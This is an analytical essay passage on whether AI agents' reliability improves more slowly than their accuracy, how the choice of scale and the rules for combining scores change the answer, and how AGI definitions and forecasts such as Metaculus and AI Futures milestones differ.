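An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. One could therefore object that the separation is temporary, and that reliability will improve as accuracy rises. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, and compare it to how a classifier that never makes a mistake can't treat one group worse than another. But they consider the point "practically vacuous" because current agents are far from perfect.

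For outcome consistency, it is possible to calculate how quickly the objection becomes correct. That score, the average of (2p − 1)² for a success rate of p on each task, is lowest when an agent is equally likely to succeed on every task:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 |
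| 99.9% | 0.996 | 1 |

An agent with 60% accuracy can succeed and fail almost at random when it repeats the same task, or it can get the same result every time. Results can't vary much between runs when accuracy is 99%, so measuring outcome consistency separately adds very little.

The severity of failures has no such limit, because the remaining 1% could be trivial mistakes or disasters. Safety engineers therefore set limits specifically for dangerous failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. An agent with 99% accuracy could meet that limit if nearly all its failures were harmless, while an agent with 99.9% accuracy would exceed it a hundredfold if all its failures were dangerous.

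In their essay for general readers, Rabanser and colleagues reply to the objection by saying that unsupervised high-stakes work requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. This requirement makes most sense for agents whose failures nobody can predict or contain. An agent that handles 1,000 cases a day fails ten times a day at 99% accuracy, once a day at 99.9%, and about once every 100 days at 99.999%. A hospital might tolerate only the last of these rates, but an online shop could easily accept ten failures a day if each cost it a few dollars.

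Rabanser and colleagues also expect the gap to persist because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. But a bookkeeper's work doesn't get harder when someone publishes a new test, so an agent could become accurate enough at bookkeeping while leading models still failed half of the latest benchmark. The objection may therefore hold for individual jobs, but it is much less convincing for a general system, which will always meet some tasks near the edge of its ability.

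### The claim that reliability has improved less than accuracy

The best-known claim about rates of progress also comes from Princeton, where Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially across 24 months of model releases while overall reliability rose only a little. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar results, so the researchers attribute the slow progress in reliability to the whole industry.

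Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but barely at all on GAIA, which tests general assistants. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. They say differences in difficulty or in how they ran the tests may also have contributed. Two benchmarks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

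In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues list three reasons why they could be wrong:

- Their choice of dimensions and metrics is partly subjective. They settled the list before running the experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence it.
- Reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, which is the objection above.
- Slower progress than accuracy isn't necessarily slow. If they extended the trend in an earlier version of their data as a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years.

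The first reason matters because a model that always fails a task gets the same outcome consistency score as one that always succeeds. On the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.76 for outcome consistency and GPT-5.5, released two years later, scored 0.83, which looks like very little progress.

The published scores contain enough information to work out what happened. They fit three runs of each task, in which case a task with mixed results scores 1/9 and every other task scores 1. Over 26 tasks, 0.76 then means seven tasks with mixed results, and 0.83 means five. The agents' success rates narrow down the rest:

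| Result over three runs | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved every time | 1 to 3 tasks | 18 or 19 tasks |
| Mixed | 7 tasks | 5 tasks |
| Failed every time | 16 to 18 tasks | 2 or 3 tasks |

Of the tasks Claude 3 Haiku solved at least once, it solved at most 30% on every attempt, compared with nearly 80% for GPT-5.5. An owner who hands over a task after seeing the agent succeed can therefore rely on GPT-5.5 far more. But the owner can infer less from a failure about whether the next attempt will fail. Of the tasks Haiku failed at least once, it failed about 70% on every attempt, compared with 30% to 40% for GPT-5.5.

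The pattern is similar on GAIA, where the most accurate and least accurate agents have the same outcome consistency, 0.84. Allowing for five runs per task, this implies that when the most accurate agent succeeds at a task, it succeeds again on the next run about 94% of the time, compared with about 61% for the least accurate agent.

Part of this improvement follows automatically from higher accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately tried to exclude that part to see whether reliability had improved by more than accuracy alone would explain, and their answer of "not much" seems right for consistency. With the effect of accuracy included, agents have clearly become more dependable on these tasks since 2024.

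### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Even with perfect metrics, which property is improving faster can depend on how one measures improvement. Suppose that over one year an agent's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and its reliability, measured as the share of cases in which it behaves reliably, rises from 90% to 96%:

| Measure of improvement | Accuracy | Reliability | Which gained more |
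| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points | 20 | 6 | Accuracy |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 0.98 | Neither |
| Share of failures removed | 50% | 60% | Reliability |

The log-odds gains are equal because the odds of success rise from 1.5 to 4 and the odds of reliable behaviour from 9 to 24, both by a factor of 2.67. All three measures are valid. A manager counting completed tasks cares about percentage points, while one who has to clean up after each failure cares about the share of failures removed.

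The same thing happens with real data. Between March and October 2026, the success rates that OpenAI estimated for its research agents rose by 23 points on tasks of two to four hours and by 22 points on tasks of four to eight hours. The longer tasks gained more in log-odds (1.28 against 1.05), but the failure rate fell by a larger share on the shorter ones (30% against 25%).

The choice of scale also creates a problem for Rabanser and colleagues' comparison of accuracy and reliability. They reject the straight-line forecast of 100% reliability in three years because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. That is sensible, but it implies measuring progress by how many times the failure rate falls tenfold, and on that scale a small rise in points near the top can be a large improvement. Their comparison uses plots of the ordinary scores. To be consistent,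 they would have to redo it on the scale they recommend for forecasting, and the gap might shrink.

Redoing it takes more than logarithms, though, because the overall reliability score is an average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, not a proportion of events. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 doesn't mean that half the failures have disappeared. It would be better to convert only the metrics that count events, such as the share of runs without a rule violation. On the airline tasks, that share rose from 35.9% for Claude 3 Haiku to 93.6% for GPT-5.5, while the success rate rose from 20.5% to 79.5%. The two gains are almost equal in percentage points (58 and 59), but rule compliance gained more in log-odds (3.3 against 2.7).

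Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the problem affects every measure of AI capability. Measuring how fast something is improving requires a scale with equal steps, such as degrees Celsius. A benchmark ranks models but doesn't measure the distances between them. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Footballing ability has no proper units, even though running speed, which is part of it, does.

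More elaborate measures have the same problem. The distances on the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on the assumed shape of the curve that links capability to benchmark scores. Other curves can fit the data equally well and would give different distances. METR's time horizons have a natural unit, minutes of human work, but Lewis doubts that capability is proportional to those minutes. In the data he uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, a single new version would have added more than all earlier progress in AI. The same step is only 1.3 doublings.

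He thinks that human time grows exponentially as tasks get harder, for people as well as machines. Each extra six points or so on METR's tests corresponds to a doubling of the horizon, so steady progress on the tests looks like exponential growth in minutes. Lewis calls this a matter of interpretation, since employers do pay for time.

Changes in the tests can also look like changes in the rate of progress. Lewis suggests this may be why the Epoch index and METR's horizons both seem to speed up in 2024, though many people take the two trends as independent confirmation. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so the same progress produces bigger differences. METR's test suite likewise combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, which probably separate models more sharply. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, and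 the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is an equally natural explanation.

If Lewis is right, there is no general answer to whether capability is improving faster than reliability, because the comparison needs a scale for each. His argument is strong against claims about rates that don't specify a scale, but many practical comparisons are still possible. Failures per thousand tasks, hours of checking and money lost all have units, and Lewis suggests that money may be the least bad measure. Researchers can also ask when each property reaches a stated level, which doesn't depend on the scale. If an agent first exceeded 95% compliance in May, plotting log-odds instead of percentages doesn't change that date.

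### Telling a lag from a slower rate

A property can lag behind another without improving more slowly. Time horizons are useful for checking this because the 50% and 80% horizons are both measured in minutes of human work. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a gap of 3.4 doublings.

At the doubling time of about 3.6 months in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, 3.4 doublings take 12.3 months. So if both horizons grow at that rate, the 80% horizon reaches 4 hours 49 minutes about a year after the 50% horizon did, and it stays a year behind indefinitely. (METR later revised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to 320 minutes. That change alone would add about two weeks.)

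Now suppose that the 80% horizon doubles only every 4.5 months:

| | Both double every 3.6 months | 80% horizon doubles every 4.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap today | 3.4 doublings | 3.4 doublings |
| Gap after a year | 3.4 doublings | 4.1 doublings |
| Delay in reaching today's 50% horizon | 12 months | 15 months |
| Delay in reaching the 50% horizon of a year from now | 12 months | 18 months |

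Today's gap is the same in both columns, so measuring it once can't distinguish a fixed lag from a slower rate of progress. If agents are much worse at 80% than at 50%, reliable performance comes later, but only measuring the gap at several dates can show whether it is falling further behind.

A lag of a fixed number of doublings also lasts fewer months when progress speeds up. The same 3.4 doublings would take 22 months at the 196-day doubling time METR calculated for the whole period from 2019, but 10 months at the 89-day doubling time it calculated for models released since 2024.

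### METR's trends at 50% and 80%

METR describes the trends in its 50% and 80% horizons as very similar. Its text gives no doubling time for the 80% horizon, but the chart Naam describes allows a rough estimate. The 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. If "a few seconds" means between 3 and 10, that is 10.5 to 12.2 doublings in six years, or one every six to seven months. The 50% horizon doubled about every six and a half months over nearly the same period. An estimate from two endpoints could miss a recent change, but the two rates look much the same over the whole period.

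Nguyen and Fithian's analysis provides indirect evidence that agents' 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. In METR's formula, the distance between an agent's two horizons depends only on the slope of its curve. If every agent has the same slope, the two horizons are always the same number of doublings apart, so they must grow at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on 11 of 12 measures, giving every agent the same slope predicted left-out results better than fitting a separate slope for each. The slopes could still differ, because separate slopes are hard to estimate from 228 tasks, and a simple model that is slightly wrong can predict better than a complex one with noisy estimates.

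Their other main finding suggests that we should expect the rates to differ temporarily even when agents improve steadily. In METR's task suite, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. The 50% horizon reaches this range first and moves quickly ahead of the 80% horizon, which catches up when it passes through the same range later. An observer who looked at only one of these periods would wrongly conclude that reliability was falling behind or overtaking.

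Some evidence suggests that the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, although its 50% horizon was the longest METR had then recorded. In OpenAI's data on its own research, the 80% horizon also seems to have grown much less than the 50% horizon between March and October 2026. But one model can easily be an exception, and the estimates from OpenAI's data are very imprecise, so the similar long-run trends seem the better guide. These trends are only part of the evidence about reliability, because an 80% horizon doesn't measure calibration, sensitivity to wording or harm.

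The estimated growth rate of even a single property can change with the tasks used to measure it. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimated doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A difference of that size between two properties measured on different tasks would therefore be very weak evidence that they advance at different rates.

### Thin evidence on autonomy and causal understanding

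The closest thing to a trend in autonomy is the fall in human interventions that Anthropic recorded among its own employees over only five months. The figures on how long Claude Code works before stopping cover a similarly short period.

For causal understanding, scores on CLadder and ARC-AGI-3 have risen steeply. But learned shortcuts may explain part of the rise on CLadder, and ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on memory and planning. We can't tell from scores like these whether causal understanding is improving faster or slower than autonomy.

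### A study that could compare all four

A better comparison would measure every property on the same jobs, so that differences between benchmarks can't pass for differences between properties. It might work like this:

1. **Choose the models.** Take about 20 models released over at least two years, with several from each half-year and from different companies. Some should be models that anyone can download, because companies withdraw old ones. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026, partly for that reason.
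2. **Write the jobs.** Prepare 120 private jobs whose difficulty varies widely, so that the oldest models can do some of them and the newest still fail some. Each job needs causes that the testers know, such as an invented tax rule that affects some entries in a company's accounts but not others.
3. **Vary the conditions.** Run each job five times in its ordinary form, five times reworded, five times with up to three corrections from a person, five times after the testers have changed one rule and said so, and five times after they have changed it without saying so. That is 3,000 runs per model and 60,000 in total.
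4. **Keep everything else fixed.** Run all the models in the same few months, with the same tools and the same limits on time and money. Use two scaffolds, at least on a sample of the jobs, in case one of them suits newer models better.
5. **Include people.** Professionals should do equivalent versions of the jobs.

The runs then give one measure for each property. Capability is the share of ordinary jobs that the model solves at least once in five runs. Reliability is the share of those jobs that it also solves in all the other ordinary and reworded runs. Harm and calibration are reported separately. Autonomy is the success rate without help divided by the success rate with corrections. Causal understanding is the share of changed jobs on which the model identifies both what the new rule affects and what it does not affect.

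To test whether the properties are separate, the researchers would remove the effect of release date and measure how strongly the remaining differences between models correlate. Twenty models would give only a rough answer. If the estimated correlation between two properties were 0.5, its 95% interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.78, which rules out identical properties but little else. With 100 models, the interval would narrow to between 0.34 and 0.63, but the test would need five times as many runs.

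To compare the rates, researchers would plot each property against release date and fit a line to it. Lines with different slopes would mean the properties advance at different rates, while parallel lines at different heights would mean that one lags behind another. The researchers should choose the main scale before seeing the data, then repeat the analysis in percentage points, log-odds and share of failures removed. If one property improves faster on all three scales, they can be fairly confident that it advances faster. If the order of the properties changes with the scale, they can still publish the date on which each property first reached the human level, which is the same on every scale.

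## Turning the measurements into a verdict or a forecast

Even a perfect study of the four properties would give evaluators four numbers, but most people want to know whether a system is generally intelligent or when one will be. A hypothetical system might score 0.9 for capability, 0.6 for reliability, 0.5 for autonomy and 0.3 for causal understanding. How close it seems to general intelligence depends on how the evaluator combines these scores.

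### Rules for combining the scores

One option is to publish all four as a profile with no total, as Burnell and colleagues do for their ten faculties. A profile keeps all the information, but it gives no verdict, and it can't rank two systems when each is better at something. The usual alternatives reduce the profile to one number:

| Rule | Calculation | Total | Gain if capability rises to 1.0 | Gain if causal understanding rises to 0.4 |
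| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | Sum ÷ 4 | 0.58 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Geometric mean | Fourth root of the product | 0.53 | 0.014 | 0.040 |
| Harmonic mean | 4 ÷ sum of (1 ÷ score) | 0.49 | 0.007 | 0.056 |
| Minimum | Weakest score | 0.30 | 0 | 0.100 |

With an average, a gain of a tenth of a point raises the result equally whichever property it comes from, so strength in one property fully makes up for weakness in another. With a geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, so a very low score pulls the result down sharply. A harmonic mean penalizes low scores even more. If this system had perfect scores on everything except causal understanding, its average would be 0.83 but its harmonic mean only 0.63. Under the minimum rule, no other score can make up for the weakest one.

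If the pass mark for the total were 0.5, the system would pass under the average or the geometric mean and fail under the other two.

Evaluators can also set a pass mark for each property. With marks of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, this system fails only on causal understanding. As with the minimum, a high score on one property can't make up for a low score on another, but the required levels can differ. The disadvantage is that where the mark is 0.5, a score of 0.49 fails just as zero does.

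The best rule depends on whether one property can make up for another in the work. Where software can check the answers, as in mathematics, capability makes up for low reliability. But making a medical system more consistent doesn't help if it misunderstands what a drug does, because it will give the same wrong advice every time. A separate pass mark for each property therefore seems the best rule for a verdict on unsupervised work, with the profile published alongside.

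Separate pass marks also avoid the need to choose a common scale for the four properties. Suppose the 0.3 for causal understanding is the share of matched question pairs in which the system got both questions right. If it got one question right in each remaining pair, it answered 65% of the individual questions correctly. Scoring by question would raise the average from 0.58 to 0.66 and make autonomy the weakest property, although the system's answers were the same. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing would score 0.25 by pair and 0.5 by question.

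Dividing each score by the human score on the same test makes the results more meaningful for AGI, but a system that gets half the human score on both a memory test and a causal test may still be much further from human ability in one than in the other.

### A measure that penalizes uneven abilities

The average, geometric mean, harmonic mean and minimum all belong to one family, the generalized means. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses this family to rescore the ten-domain battery from human psychology, whose creators take a plain average. For n scores, the formula is:

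M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths make up for weaknesses. It gives the average at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls without limit. Fourati's overall measure is the average of M(p) over every p from −1 to 1:

| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (average) | 27% | 58% |
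| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Overall measure | 7% | 24% |

(The 58% is a point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give for GPT-5.)

Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest component often limits an engineered system. An average hides a weak component. If GPT-5's score for storing long-term memories rose from 0 to 30%, its average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

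The exact figures aren't very reliable, though. A geometric mean with a zero in it is always zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing zeros with 1% instead would raise the geometric mean to 39% and make the overall measure about 36%, while using one billionth would lower the geometric mean to 8%. No memory test is precise enough to show which substitute is right.

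The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five areas of general knowledge and none in culture. Its arithmetic mean across the five is 80%, but Fourati calculates a geometric mean of 6.3%, which is an odd summary of a model with full marks in science and history.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which range from 10% to 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. That is weak support, because the 24% and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things and could be close by coincidence. Fourati's basic objection to averages holds without it.

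### One system under three definitions

Before we can apply actual definitions to the invented system, we need to say what its scores mean. Suppose it matches the median skilled adult on 90% of cognitive tasks under good conditions, and completes 60% of those tasks every time in repeated and reworded runs. Suppose also that it succeeds half as often without help as with a few corrections, and gets 30% of the matched causal pairs right.

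| Definition | Relevant scores | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues): skilled-adult level on most cognitive tasks | Capability 0.9 | AGI |
| OpenAI's Charter: "highly autonomous" and better than people at most valuable work | Capability 0.9, autonomy 0.5 | Not AGI |
| Gary Marcus: flexible and general, with reliability comparable to a person's | Capability 0.9, reliability 0.6 | Depends on the human score |

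The verdict under Marcus's definition depends on professionals' results as well as the system's. The system qualifies if professionals complete 55% of the tasks every time under the same conditions, but not if they complete 80%.

None of these definitions explicitly requires causal understanding, where the system scored worst. A hospital or bank that cares about it has to add its own requirement. Even definitions based on capability alone can disagree, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%. If the 0.9 came from their test battery, the system would not qualify as AGI under their definition.

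### What the Metaculus questions require

Forecasters face the same problem, because someone has to decide whether the predicted event has happened. In an article on a Korean blog, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Jason Lee (2026) criticizes the *State of AI Report 2026* for predicting "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which leaves no criterion for scoring the prediction.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has two AGI questions with detailed criteria. The easier one, now called "weakly general", originally had the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. In that version, a single system has to:

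- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on sentences that require common sense to interpret
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. A collection of separate specialist programs doesn't count. Nobody has to run the tests if the developers credibly state that their system could pass them. If people disagree, the question's author and two experts chosen by the author decide by vote.

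Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces criteria for the harder, "general" question. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields, and reach a set accuracy on another benchmark with one answer per problem. A single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the car, so an erratic system could pass both by luck, despite the word "reliably" in the Turing test criterion. Assembling the car also requires physical skill, which many definitions of AGI leave out.

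### What the AI Futures milestones require

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would prefer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the expert-level milestone from the first section, can automate all white-collar work.

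The original SAR definition, in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, explicitly required the system to be faster than the best human researcher and cheap enough to run in many copies. The newer wording covers speed and cost indirectly, along with reliability, autonomy and any causal understanding that research needs, because a sensible company would consider all of them before making that choice. But no company is likely to face exactly that choice, so observers will have to guess what a company would do.

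The Metaculus criteria are easier to check but further from what people care about. A system could build the model car and still be a poor employee, and one that runs a research laboratory might fail the criteria because it has no robot arm.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that they don't know which benchmark time horizon corresponds to their Automated Coder milestone, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

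### How the dates differ

| Milestone | Reliability | Autonomy | Causal understanding | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Named for one test, with no number of runs | Not named | Indirectly, in learning the game | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general | One success is enough for two tests | Required for the car | Not named | November 2030 |
| SAR | Implied | Required, within AI research | Implied | Likely in 2027 |
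| TED-AI | Implied | Implied, for all white-collar work | Implied | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The Metaculus dates come from a 2026 listing, which also gives wide ranges: September 2026 to November 2029 for the weakly general system and March 2028 to October 2036 for the general one. In October 2025, the dates were October 2027 and June 2033, according to the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). The date for the general system has since moved about two and a half years earlier, while the date for the weakly general one has barely moved. One possible reason is that the weakly general date now depends less on progress in AI than on when somebody demonstrates, or credibly claims, all four abilities in one system.

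These forecasts can change quickly. The Decoder reported that the forecast date for the general system had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year.

The AI Futures dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They moved mainly because of a METR report from inside Anthropic, which estimated that the company's AI progress is about twice its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Most of Lifland and colleagues' extrapolations have SAR arriving between February 2027 and mid-2028. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Such scores mostly show capability, while SAR also requires reliability and autonomy. Some of the other extrapolations use the share of research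 that Anthropic has automated, which is a measure closer to SAR. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Different definitions don't explain all the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Lee adds that it may cost at most five times as much as a person. This standard is broadly similar to TED-AI and in some ways easier to meet, yet the experts' median date was 2050. They answered in April and May 2026, before the METR report, and they were asked when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could happen later than AGI itself. But neither difference seems large enough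 to explain a two-decade gap, so the two groups must also disagree about the pace of progress.

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. These results are a good reason to doubt the 2050 date but weaker evidence for 2027, because a forecaster can be right about 18 months of progress and still be wrong about when a system will replace a whole profession.

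### A template for a forecast question

A forecast question about one of the four properties could use this form:

*By [date], will [independent tester] report that [one AI system in a fixed configuration] reached [threshold] for [property] on [task set], with [number] runs of each task, [human help allowed] and a budget of [amount] per task?*

For example: by 31 December 2028, will an accounting body that doesn't sell AI report that one commercially available system correctly completed at least 270 of 300 bookkeeping cases in all five runs, with at most one clarifying question per run, no corrections and a budget of $20 per run? That question is about reliability. The other properties need different thresholds on the same cases:

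| Property | Illustrative threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Capability | Solves 285 cases at least once in five runs |
| Reliability | Solves 270 cases in all five runs |
| Autonomy | Succeeds without help at least 95% as often as with up to three corrections |
| Causal understanding | In 270 cases, identifies which entries a changed tax rule affects and which it doesn't |

Ideally the thresholds would come from bookkeepers who had done equivalent cases. Whoever writes the question should also specify how the tester chooses the cases, who decides whether an answer is correct, and what happens if nobody runs the test. If a missing test counted as a "no", the result could depend on research funding rather than on what AI can do, so it is better to arrange the test in advance or cancel the question.

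Careful wording matters because people exploit loopholes in resolution criteria, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The post also says that AI forecasters now match or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, so custom questions are cheap to answer. Their accuracy on unusual questions is less certain.

A forecaster who answers the four questions separately still has to combine the answers. Suppose the chances of reaching the thresholds by the end of 2028 are 90% for capability, 60% for reliability, 70% for autonomy and 50% for causal understanding. If the properties were independent, the chance that one system reached all four would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 19%. If they were so closely linked that a system reaching the hardest threshold always reached the others, the chance would be 50%. The real figure is probably in between, and the forecaster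 can narrow the range by estimating directly the probability that a single system meets all four thresholds.
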